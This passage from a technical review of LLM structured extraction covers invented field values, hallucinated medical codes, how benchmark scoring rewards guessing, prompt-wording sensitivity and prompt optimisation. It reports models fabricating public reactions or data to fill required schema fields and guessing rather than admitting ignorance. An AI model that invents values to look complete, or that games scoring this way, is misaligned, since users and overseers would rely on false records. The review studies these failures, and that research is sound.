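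On the support tickets, none of the three Claude models invented anything in any format. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 replied in prose all 20 times, declining to fill in the required form. Opus 4.8 returned JSON with two fields of its own, a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This also broke the requested schema, but a program could be written to recognise it. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled every required field correctly, so their refusals depended on the missing evidence and not on the schema alone. Sonnet 4.6 invented public reactions in 90% of the required forms for posts, but it never invented a customer's words or mood. Usman suggests that training may treat words attributed to an individual as more harmful than a summary of a crowd, but the experiment did not test this.

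#### How far the experiment can be trusted

Usman worked alone on the benchmark but has released the scripts, the scoring program and all the outputs, so others can repeat it. The documents are similar posts built from templates, so 40 trials on them carry less information than 40 on unrelated documents. The published confidence intervals (91% to 100% for the models that always invented content) are therefore probably too narrow.

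A larger problem is that the sentiment field in the required form has no correct value, so a model must invent one or break the schema. The 100% rate shows what happens when a schema allows no honest answer. The middle column of the table is more relevant to a well-designed schema, and GPT-5.5 invented nothing in that condition. The comparison with prose is also imperfect, because a short paragraph can leave out a theme or quotation that the form requires. Some readers might also accept 12,400 likes as weak evidence of a positive reaction, which Usman's rule does not allow.

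Usman accessed the commercial models through the vendors' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman assumes that these instructions could only make the models invent fewer values, but an instruction to complete every task might make them invent more. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which may behave differently. The practical advice depends less on the model. Every required category should include a value for missing evidence, and the developer should test whether the model uses that value when a document doesn't contain the answer.

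### Values from memory

Some schemas require values that do not appear in any document. A hospital may want to link each finding in a note to its code in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary in which every concept has a numeric identifier. If the note mentions an "airway", for example, the record should contain 89187006. A conventional classifier selects the code from a fixed list, whereas a language model has to write it digit by digit from what it learned in training.

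In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often the resulting codes do not exist. They tested three models on hospital discharge summaries and checked every code against the current US edition of SNOMED CT. The table shows the percentage of codes missing from that edition.

| Model | Model finds the terms and writes codes | Terms given, model writes codes | Model chooses from retrieved codes |
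|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 0.003 |

If each distinct code is counted only once, the share of non-existent codes rises to between 19% and 55% in the settings without retrieval. The models therefore invented many different codes and produced most of them only a few times. Giving the models the exact terms did not help, so they had trouble recalling the codes rather than finding the terms.

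The terms with the most invented codes were mostly short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, MCH and RDW. Born and colleagues found that, for each model and setting, at least half of the 100 terms with the highest rates of invention had a valid code in the reference data. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from another medical vocabulary, LOINC, instead of a SNOMED CT code. For MCV it gave 787-2, which is a correct LOINC code for that measurement.

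Almost all the non-existent codes broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules. The last digit of a code serves as a check on the others, and the models usually got it wrong. A short program can therefore reject most of the invented codes without consulting the vocabulary. It cannot reject retired codes, which made up around 4% of the distinct codes the models wrote.

It also cannot reject a real code for the wrong concept, which was a more common error. With the terms given, 45% of Opus 4.6's codes matched the reference and 14% did not exist, so the remaining 41% were real codes that did not match. The 41% may be too high because most of the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system to relabel the test documents. They acknowledge that this favours their product in comparisons of accuracy. The relabelling has much less effect on the count of non-existent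 codes, which anyone can check against the published vocabulary.

The prompts may have contributed to the problem. When the researchers supplied the terms, the prompt required exactly one numeric code for each and offered no way to decline. Another prompt, which also required each term's position in the note, included an instruction to write 000000000 if uncertain. With that prompt too, non-existent codes made up 12% to 19% of the output. If those figures include 000000000, they overstate how often the models invented a code.

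Retrieval almost eliminated the non-existent codes. A search program found five candidate concepts for each term and the model chose one, so it could copy a code instead of recalling it. But the links were still unreliable. Opus 4.6's F1 fell from 61% to 23%, although a separate measure of overlap between its labels and the reference rose from 9% to 15%.

#### Why rare facts are hard to recall

A theory by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explains why a model writes a plausible code when it cannot recall the right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue large amounts of text. They compare generating true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones, and prove that

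$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate when its own probabilities are used to answer "is it valid?" for a set of statements. Half of these are true statements from the training distribution, and half are random false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training distribution, which pretraining tends to make small.

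A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so a model that cannot tell the dates apart will mostly generate wrong ones. The model cannot work out a birthday from other facts, so it depends on having seen the date often enough in training. Under simplifying assumptions, the theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

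SNOMED CT codes are like birthdays in this respect, because nothing about the word "airway" implies the code 89187006. But the theory matches the evidence only loosely. Born and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a concept occurs in discharge summaries and how often the models invented its code, with a correlation of about −0.04. The theory, though, is about how often the code itself appears in training text. Clinicians write "MCV" very often but probably almost never write its code next to it, so the code for a very common term can still be rare. The theory also describes models straight after pretraining, and all three models in the study had further training.

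#### True facts in the wrong record

A model can also fill a field from memory when the answer should come from the document. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) tested a small model that collected calculation parameters from physics papers. The model sometimes entered 3.64 ångströms, the known lattice constant of penta-graphene, for papers on unrelated materials. A physicist skimming the table might accept this number because it is a real lattice constant. The model also made up smooth series of numbers, such as cohesive energies stepping from −7.1 to −7.7 electronvolts. These examples come from one small model and do not indicate how common the error is in larger ones.

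In relation extraction, the added fact may even be true of the right entity but missing from the text. From the sentence "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple", a model could extract that Apple has its headquarters in California. To remove such additions, *ODKE+* (2025), a system that extracts facts for a knowledge base, uses a language model to check each extracted fact against the passage and keeps only those that the passage explicitly supports.

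A complete ban on background knowledge would not work either. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) cites the phrase "Idaho businesswoman", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that Idaho is a place. Human annotators also rely on such knowledge when they write the reference labels. A schema therefore needs a rule about which inferences are acceptable. It might allow a model to recognise Idaho as a US state but not to add the woman's birthplace.

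Memory of training data can also make a model look better at extraction than it is. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to extract data from 536 papers, some of which the models may have seen in training. OpenAI does not publish a list of its training documents, so the researchers could not check whether they had. They argue that memory was probably not the main reason for the models' accuracy, partly because the models did worst on fields that required judgment, where memory would help least. But the models would also do worst on those fields if memory had raised their scores on the others. A more direct test would be to change a number in a paper and see whether the extracted value changes with it.

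### The incentive to guess

Pretraining can explain why a model lacks a fact, but not why it then gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare and improve their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining.

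A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess earns on average

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With penalties of 3 and 9, it should be more than 75% and 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks adopt such penalties and state them in each question, so that a model can adjust.

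Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

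Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that common scoring rules can discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, but not how much of the models' guessing came from such rules.

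Some evidence suggests that training affects whether models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Human preferences may have the opposite effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, notes that human raters often prefer confident answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident even when unsure.

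#### Scoring rules for extraction

The argument needs adjusting for structured extraction because null can be a correct answer. Let $a$ be the probability that a field is absent from the document and $p$ the probability that the model's best candidate is the right value. If the metric credits correct nulls, as LlamaIndex's does, the expected score is $a$ for writing null and $p$ for writing the candidate, so the model should fill the field only if $p$ is greater than $a$. In the traffic-accident ruling, a model that has understood the text should be almost certain that it gives no percentage for psychological disability, so inventing 10% would lower the model's expected score.

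F1 over non-null values also penalises guesses, though less than one might expect. It equals $2\,TP/(M+G)$, where $M$ and $G$ now count only the non-null values in the output and in the correct record. One more guess adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $p > F_1/2$. A system with an F1 of 0.80 gains from any guess that is more than 40% likely to be right. Recall alone does not penalise wrong values, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe is therefore strongest where evaluators reward coverage and ignore surplus values.

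#### Does the incentive explain PhantomFill?

GPT-5.5 invented reactions almost exclusively when every other answer would have broken the schema. It almost never invented one in prose and never did so when the schema had an escape value, so it does not appear to guess whenever it is unsure. Usman's explanation is that developers train models to treat following a format as a strict requirement and admitting ignorance as only a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not examine how any of the models were trained.

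Benchmarks do reward valid output. In the test by Singh and colleagues, an output that breaks the schema scores zero on every value, however honest it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions and gives no credit for declining to answer. GPT-5.5's behaviour therefore fits a reward for valid output better than a reward for guessing under uncertainty.

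The open-weight models invented reactions even in prose, where they were free to decline. A learned habit of guessing would explain this, but so would a failure to detect that the replies were missing. The Claude models' behavior is hard to explain by benchmark incentives alone. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company, which presumably cares about similar benchmarks for both, yet Haiku 4.5 refused every required form about public reactions and Sonnet 4.6 filled in most of them. Sonnet 4.6 invented nothing for the support tickets, however, although the missing transcript made the answers just as uncertain. Differences in how the company trained each model probably matter, but outsiders cannot see them.

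Some tests of structured output go further and require a made-up value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting records from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model cannot fill from the image. The model should use the schema's default value if there is one. Otherwise, it should enter the first category on the list for a field with fixed categories, or a placeholder made of hash signs for a text field. Readers can easily recognise the hash signs as a placeholder, but if the first category is "positive", a model that follows these rules will report a positive sentiment for which the image contains no evidence.

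## How rewording a prompt changes the extraction

Deleting *SO-Bench*'s rules for required fields from the prompt would probably change the records extracted from the same images. Edits that seem to leave the task unchanged can also change the records. They shift token probabilities, which can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely, and they can resolve an ambiguity in the schema's definitions.

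Each token of a record depends on the prompt $P$ as well as on the document, so any edit to $P$ changes the probabilities at least slightly. Suppose that, for some flag in a hospital note, a model gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and "not documented" 0.45, and a new wording cuts the odds of "no" by a third. The probability of "no" falls to 0.45, and software that always takes the most probable token now writes "not documented". If "no" had started at 0.98, the same cut would have left it at 0.97 and the record would not have changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompt wordings for models that judge answers. Consistent with this account, the wording with less consistent verdicts was less consistent mainly on questions that were already borderline under the other.

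Definitions matter because no schema covers every case. Murin's schema allows "yes", "no" and "not documented" for each flag. Suppose a note mentions a "palliative approach" but no formal consultation with the palliative care team. The prompt that has the model look for evidence first requires "no". The prose prompt and the questionnaire specify only that such a mention does not count, so the model could answer either "no" or "not documented". For a patient with delirium but no dementia, the prose prompt and the questionnaire require "no" under cognitive impairment, while the evidence-first prompt accepts either answer. A model could therefore follow all three prompts and still return different records. A developer can remove this kind of difference by writing the rule into the schema, but careful wording may not make a close decision any easier.

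### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest measures compare scores. If $S_j$ is the score, such as F1, under wording $j$ of $n$ wordings, and $\bar S$ is their mean, the range and the standard deviation are

$$R = \max_j S_j - \min_j S_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(S_j - \bar S)^2}$$

Five wordings that score 78, 80, 80, 81 and 86 have a range of 8 points and a standard deviation of about 2.7. The range depends only on the best and worst wordings, and it can only grow as a researcher tries more wordings. Ranges from studies with different numbers of prompts are therefore not comparable.

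Early work mostly used such measures. FormatSpread (2023) measured the range in performance across prompts that differed only in formatting. According to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of sensitivity to rewordings that keep the prompt's intent, and criticized announcements of new models for often leaving sensitivity out. *ProSA* (2024) found that larger models were not always more robust. The three early studies predate the models that developers use now.

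Rewording a prompt can change the extracted records without changing the score. If two wordings each get 90 of 100 fields right, the range of scores is zero, but the ten errors may fall in entirely different fields, so the outputs differ in 20 places. Researchers can detect this by comparing the outputs directly, most simply by measuring the share of fields on which they agree.

That share looks high whenever one answer dominates. Suppose two prompts label the same 100 notes for one flag:

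| Answer under the first prompt | Answer under the second prompt | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| not documented | not documented | 80 |
| yes | yes | 8 |
| no | not documented | 12 |

The answers agree on 88 notes, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.88. Much of this would occur even if the answers had nothing to do with each other, because both prompts mostly produce "not documented". Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

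$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of notes that get label $k$ under the first and second prompt, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The shares are 0.80 and 0.92 for "not documented", 0.08 and 0.08 for "yes", and 0.12 and 0 for "no". Chance agreement is therefore 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.12 × 0, or about 0.742, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or about 0.53. If a researcher merges "no" with "not documented", the outputs agree on every note and kappa is 1, because the original outputs differ only on whether a note rules a finding out or doesn't mention it.

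Kappa becomes unreliable when a label is rare. If one prompt gives "yes" for one of 100 notes and "not documented" for the rest, and the other prompt gives "not documented" for all 100, the outputs agree on 99 notes but kappa is 0. Murin therefore excluded flags with fewer than ten positive answers from the medians. For a field that holds a list, a common measure is the number of entries the two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. If one list contains heart failure and kidney injury and the other contains only heart failure, the score is 1/2.

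### Three prompts for one clinical schema

Murin's June 2026 study gives the most detailed measurements for structured extraction. It compared the prose prompt, the evidence-first prompt and the questionnaire on discharge summaries from one US hospital. Two models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, filled the 17 flags and chose a main reason for admission from 47 categories. The temperature was set to zero, which turns off deliberate random sampling of tokens.

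| Agreement between prompts | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, median kappa with three values | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Flags, median kappa after merging "no" and "not documented" | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Main admission reason, share of notes with the same category | 68–74% | 88–89% |

The figures for the flags come from 1,500 notes that both models processed, and the nano figures for admission reasons come from 6,500 notes. Nano's median kappa on the flags was between 0.65 and 0.70 in five samples of 150 to 5,000 notes, so the result is not due to an unusual sample.

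Rewording the prompt rarely turned a "yes" into a "no". In the 6,500 notes, which only nano processed under all three prompts, 68.6% of disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% between "yes" and "not documented", and 1.9% between "yes" and "no". The larger model seems to have confused "no" with "not documented" more than nano did, since merging the two raised its median kappa by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for nano. This conflicts with a passage in which Murin attributes the confusion mainly to the smaller model.

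The models also differed widely on individual flags, despite near-identical medians of 0.69 and 0.68. The larger model's kappa was 0.40 lower than nano's for acute kidney injury and 0.42 higher for cognitive impairment. After merging, it was also higher for kidney injury, by 0.06. A developer who moves to a larger model may therefore get more stable answers on whether a finding is present but less stable ones on whether the note rules it out.

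Murin concludes that the schema itself causes much of the disagreement, because it requires a distinction that the models do not draw consistently. Murin acknowledges that merging labels would remove some disagreement in any data, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. Some of the disagreement may instead come from the model following different instructions. For example, the prompts contain conflicting rules about delirium, and the questionnaire includes an instruction to use "no" sparingly, with special warnings for four flags.

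Murin had a model rewrite the questionnaire because its answers differed systematically from those of the other prompts. The rewrite cut the disagreements in the targeted groups from 547 to 75. All the agreement figures were measured after this revision, so three prompts that different developers wrote independently would probably agree less.

#### Rewording compared with changing the model

Rewording the prompt changed the main admission reason that GPT-5.4 extracted on about one note in eight. It changed nano's main reason on 26% to 32% of notes. Switching between the two models with the same prompt changed the main reason more often, on 46% to 48% of notes. The flags also differed more between models than between prompts. The median kappa between the two models with the same prompt was only 0.32 to 0.43, well below the agreement between prompts within either model.

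A vendor's model upgrade can therefore change a database more than a new prompt would. Murin recommends keeping the model version fixed and repeating the comparison before switching to another. However, neither comparison shows which output was better, and the switch from nano to GPT-5.4 may have corrected many errors.

Rewording the prompt changed the output more when the categories were less clear. With nano, the three prompts produced the same functional status, such as "independent" or "dependent", on 96% to 97% of notes. They agreed on the patient's condition at discharge on 70% to 84% of notes, partly because the model defaulted to "unchanged" more often under some prompts than others. Disagreements about admission reasons were concentrated in leftover categories such as "other". The model assigned "other infection" to 11.8% of notes under the prose prompt and to about 7.5% under each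 of the other two. If a hospital tracking these infections switched from the prose prompt to one of the others, it could mistake the effect of the switch for a fall in infections of more than a third.

Murin's study has no correct records to compare against, so it measures stability, not accuracy. It covers one vendor and one kind of document. Its three prompts differ in structure and in some of their rules as well as in wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates such rewrites from trivial edits like a typo, a line break or a synonym, and treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument, which would make Murin's three prompts three different instruments.

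### Smaller edits

Extraction studies seldom isolate small edits, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks. The order of instruction and text can matter a great deal. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) describes a test in which one model identified a protocol in all ten trials when the task came before the text, and in none when the text came first. With the text first, Gemini 3.1 succeeded in 30% of trials and ChatGPT-5.4 in 10%. A self-reflection step raised these rates to 100% and 30%, so it did not reliably make up for a bad order. The effect is too large to be chance, but it may not be typical, since the test covered one task with ten trials per condition. A developer can test both orders in minutes.

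Romanov and Niederer also cite a change of 5.5 to 10.5 points from "prompt ordering" in data extraction. They list it among results on few-shot prompts, so "prompt ordering" probably refers to the order of the demonstrations rather than the wording of the instruction.

Synonyms have a smaller but measurable effect on models that judge text, a task that resembles filling a category field because the model picks one label from a short list. In one pair of prompts from Bellibatlu and colleagues, the first begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second "Is the following statement accurate?", and both require YES or NO. Across 25 models and ten such pairs, rewording reduced agreement on factual statements by 5.7 percentage points compared with running the same prompt twice. The researchers checked that both prompts allowed the same answers and that neither reversed the question,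 but they concede that "factually correct" and "accurate" may not be exact synonyms for every model.

Similarity in meaning poorly predicts whether two prompts will produce the same results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared paraphrases with a sentence-embedding similarity between 0.92 and 0.95, where 1 means identical. Kappa between the resulting judgments still ranged from 0.0 to 0.7. The correlation between similarity and stability was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero, and no wording was best throughout. Developers therefore have to run a reworded prompt, not just read it, to find out whether it is safe to use.

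Some edits that look minor change the task. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that small changes to a judge's prompt could shift its alignment score by 1 to 5 points. The paper's example is removing an instruction to give the top score by default, which changes a scoring rule rather than the wording.

Newer and larger models are still sensitive to rewording. *Brittlebench* (2026) reworded prompts in public benchmarks without changing their meaning, and separated the variation in scores due to the prompt from that due to question difficulty. Variation due to the prompt persisted across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings, and was large enough to change the ranking of models.

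Researchers can make an average score less dependent on any one wording by using several. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of relation extraction, drew one of ten instruction templates at random for each test item. One template is an instruction to determine the type of relationship between two names, and another is a request for the most appropriate relation label. To learn how much the results differ between wordings, a researcher also has to run several templates on the same items.

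### Variation between identical runs

A model can return different records even when the prompt is unchanged. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but its output can still vary. Vendors process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the rounding in the calculations, which is enough to reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Larger differences also occur, as between the two runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in RISE's tests.

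A comparison of two prompts therefore mixes the effect of rewording with the model's own variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues separated them by running each item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. They then computed

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}$$

where $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share of items with the same answer under both wordings, and $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is the share with the same answer when the prompt is identical. A negative value means that rewording changed more answers than a mere repeat did. The table shows results for a task in which models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

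| Model | Same answer, identical prompt | Same answer, reworded prompt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | −33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 |

Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating when the prompt stayed the same, but rewording the prompt changed a third of its ratings. Repeating the prompt alone would have made the model look perfectly stable. Of the four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the smallest drop in agreement when the prompt was reworded, but only because its ratings changed so often between identical runs that there was little agreement to lose. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about the effect of wording where agreement between identical runs was below 90%.

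Ratings on a scale were the most sensitive of the four tasks. Averaged over the models whose repeated runs were stable enough, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same vendor resemble one another, so the researchers did not count them as fully independent evidence. After this correction, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points, their threshold for practical importance.

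Another way to remove random variation is to run each prompt many times and compare the most frequent answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each. The most frequent answer was the same under both prompts on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and on seven of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and both models are old, but the result shows that taking a majority vote over repeated runs does not always remove the effect of a prompt's wording.

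*AgentJudgeBench* found that prompts had a much larger effect than sampling. One judge's alignment score varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, while the format of the prompt changed it by more than 5 points. With a different judge and a different model being judged, the format effect changed in size and, on hard queries, in direction. The 0.6-point figure may understate the variation between runs, because changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in a score averaged over 3,771 items.

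Murin ran each prompt only once per note and model, assuming that temperature zero ruled out random variation. GPT-5.4's admission reason changed on about 12% of notes, but without repeats we can't tell how many of those would have changed with the same prompt. A team measuring sensitivity in its own documents should run at least one prompt twice and subtract the rate of change between those two runs from the rate between different wordings, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did.

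### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies arose because scoring programs marked equivalent answers differently. For example, a model might answer "12%" under one wording of the prompt and "12 per cent" under another, while the program accepts only the first. They tested seven models, all released by April 2025, on six benchmarks of question answering and mathematics, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers once with the usual automatic methods and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

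The usual way to score ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without reading an answer. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under this method ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which is impossible with 12 templates and a standard deviation that small. A range of 0.017 would fit.) The ranking of the four open-weight models was also more stable with the judge, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

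For the mathematics benchmark, the scoring program simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct answer, and the scores were about as stable as with the judge. An extraction team can do something similar for dates, amounts and units.

The strongest evidence against the conclusion comes from the study's own human annotators, who marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions, and varied with the template on the other 27%. The share of questions with no change ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as showing that templates have little effect. That is reasonable for a benchmark average, in which gains and losses cancel, but the figures are less reassuring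 for a hospital that needs each patient's record to be right. However, a question counts toward the 27% even if only one of the 12 templates gave a different result.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a judge's verdicts also depend on the wording of its own prompt, which is a good reason to test a judge before relying on it. This does not explain the stable scores that Hua and colleagues found, because they used one fixed prompt for the judge and gave it the correct answer, which makes its task much easier than rating coherence. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also produced nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge.

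None of the six benchmarks involved extraction, but the argument applies well to free-text fields, where a strict comparison penalises harmless rewording. It cannot explain Murin's results, because Murin compared labels from a fixed list, and "no" and "not documented" mean different things. Some differences that an evaluator would rightly ignore still matter to the software that receives the record. A numeric database field may reject "12 per cent" where it would accept 12, so a prompt wording that produces the phrase more often causes more failures.

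### Searching for a better prompt automatically

Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction*, tested automatic prompt search on triple extraction. The model received a text and a list of allowed relations, usually 100, and had to return triples such as (Gabriel Maura, member of, Royal Spanish Academy). The researchers compared three optimisers:

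- **APE** is the early method of Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, which searches only for an instruction.
- **TextGrad** uses a model's written criticism of the results to revise the prompt over several rounds.
- **DSPy**, with an optimiser called MIPROv2, proposes instructions and sets of demonstrations, and searches for the best combination of the two.

Llama 3.3 70B reached an F1 of 0.62 with the starting prompt. TextGrad raised this to 0.67, APE to 0.69 and DSPy to 0.72. DSPy's prompt increased recall from 0.59 to 0.71 and precision from 0.68 to 0.74, so the model missed fewer triples and a smaller share of those it returned were wrong. The gain was larger on a harder task with 800 allowed relations instead of 100, where F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

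The comparison favors the search in two ways. The starting prompt only listed inputs and outputs, and an experienced person would have written something better. DSPy's prompt also contained demonstrations, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the wording. Two of DSPy's instructions, of 77 and 100 words, gave the same F1 on the validation data, which suggests that some differences in wording mattered little once the prompt was reasonably complete.

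The search also narrowed the differences between six ways of setting up the task, including one in which the model reasoned step by step and one in which it criticised and revised its own triples. F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the search and from 0.69 to 0.73 after it. The researchers did not reword the final prompts to see whether the output changed, so these results do not show that a search removes prompt sensitivity. An optimiser that rewards only F1 will not favour a stable prompt over a fragile one with the same score. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) criticises earlier research for measuring sensitivity without using it to guide the search.

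#### Moving the prompt to another model or dataset

Searching for a prompt takes time and many model calls, so it matters whether the resulting prompt also works with other models. The researchers gave the prompt that DSPy had found with Llama 3.3 70B to five other models. The table shows F1 for triples.

| Model that extracts | Starting prompt | Prompt found with the same model | Prompt found with Llama 3.3 70B |
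|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The borrowed prompt did at least as well as each model's own optimised prompt. In the one test in the other direction, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.68 with the prompt that DSPy had found with Phi-4, compared with 0.62 with the starting prompt and 0.72 with its own optimised prompt. The choice of model still mattered more than the choice of optimised prompt, since the same prompt scored 0.54 with Granite and 0.76 with DeepSeek V3. All six models are now old, and the study did not test whether a prompt carries over from one generation of models to the next.

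Prompts transferred much less well between datasets. SynthIE consists of texts that a model generated from known triples, while REBEL consists of Wikipedia abstracts that a program matched with triples. On SynthIE, a prompt search with SynthIE's own examples raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.70, while a search with REBEL's examples raised it only to 0.63. On REBEL, F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.35 with REBEL's own examples, but only to 0.26 with SynthIE's. When the model returned only triples, without first listing entities and relations, the prompt from REBEL lowered F1 on SynthIE from 0.63 to 0.59.

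Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues suggest that demonstrations and summaries from the wrong dataset bias the prompt. Each dataset has its own conventions about which facts count as triples, and a prompt search can pick these up from the examples. The conventions are useful to any model working on the same data but may cause errors on other datasets. A team that changes its model can reasonably start from the old prompt, but a team that moves to a new type of document needs new labelled examples and probably a new search.

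## Choosing the examples in the prompt

A team with labelled examples can use the same few as demonstrations for every document, or have a program choose them from the labelled pool for each document. Much of the research on the second approach starts from two systems built on GPT-3. *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) finds named entities, and *GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extracts relations. The GPT-3 models are obsolete, but newer systems still follow the same steps.

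### What demonstrations convey

Demonstrations show the model the output format that the parser needs. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 sentences with special characters around each entity, and it usually marked new sentences the same way. When a prompt had only a few examples and none contained an entity, GPT-3 had no marking to copy and produced a different format, writing "Japan [Organization Entity] get lucky win".

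Examples also show the model what the annotators meant by each label. Zhang and Colavizza (2025), in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 13 collections of old newspapers and commentaries in five languages. Adding one randomly chosen article with its correct labels to the prompt raised the average F1 from 0.434 to 0.554. The three sets of commentaries account for nearly two-thirds of that gain. On the German commentaries F1 rose from 0.241 to 0.671, while on one set of German newspapers it rose only from 0.367 to 0.386. A model probably needs no example to recognise a person or a place, but it can hardly guess the commentaries' less obvious labels, such as "work" for a cited publication and "scope" for a volume number.

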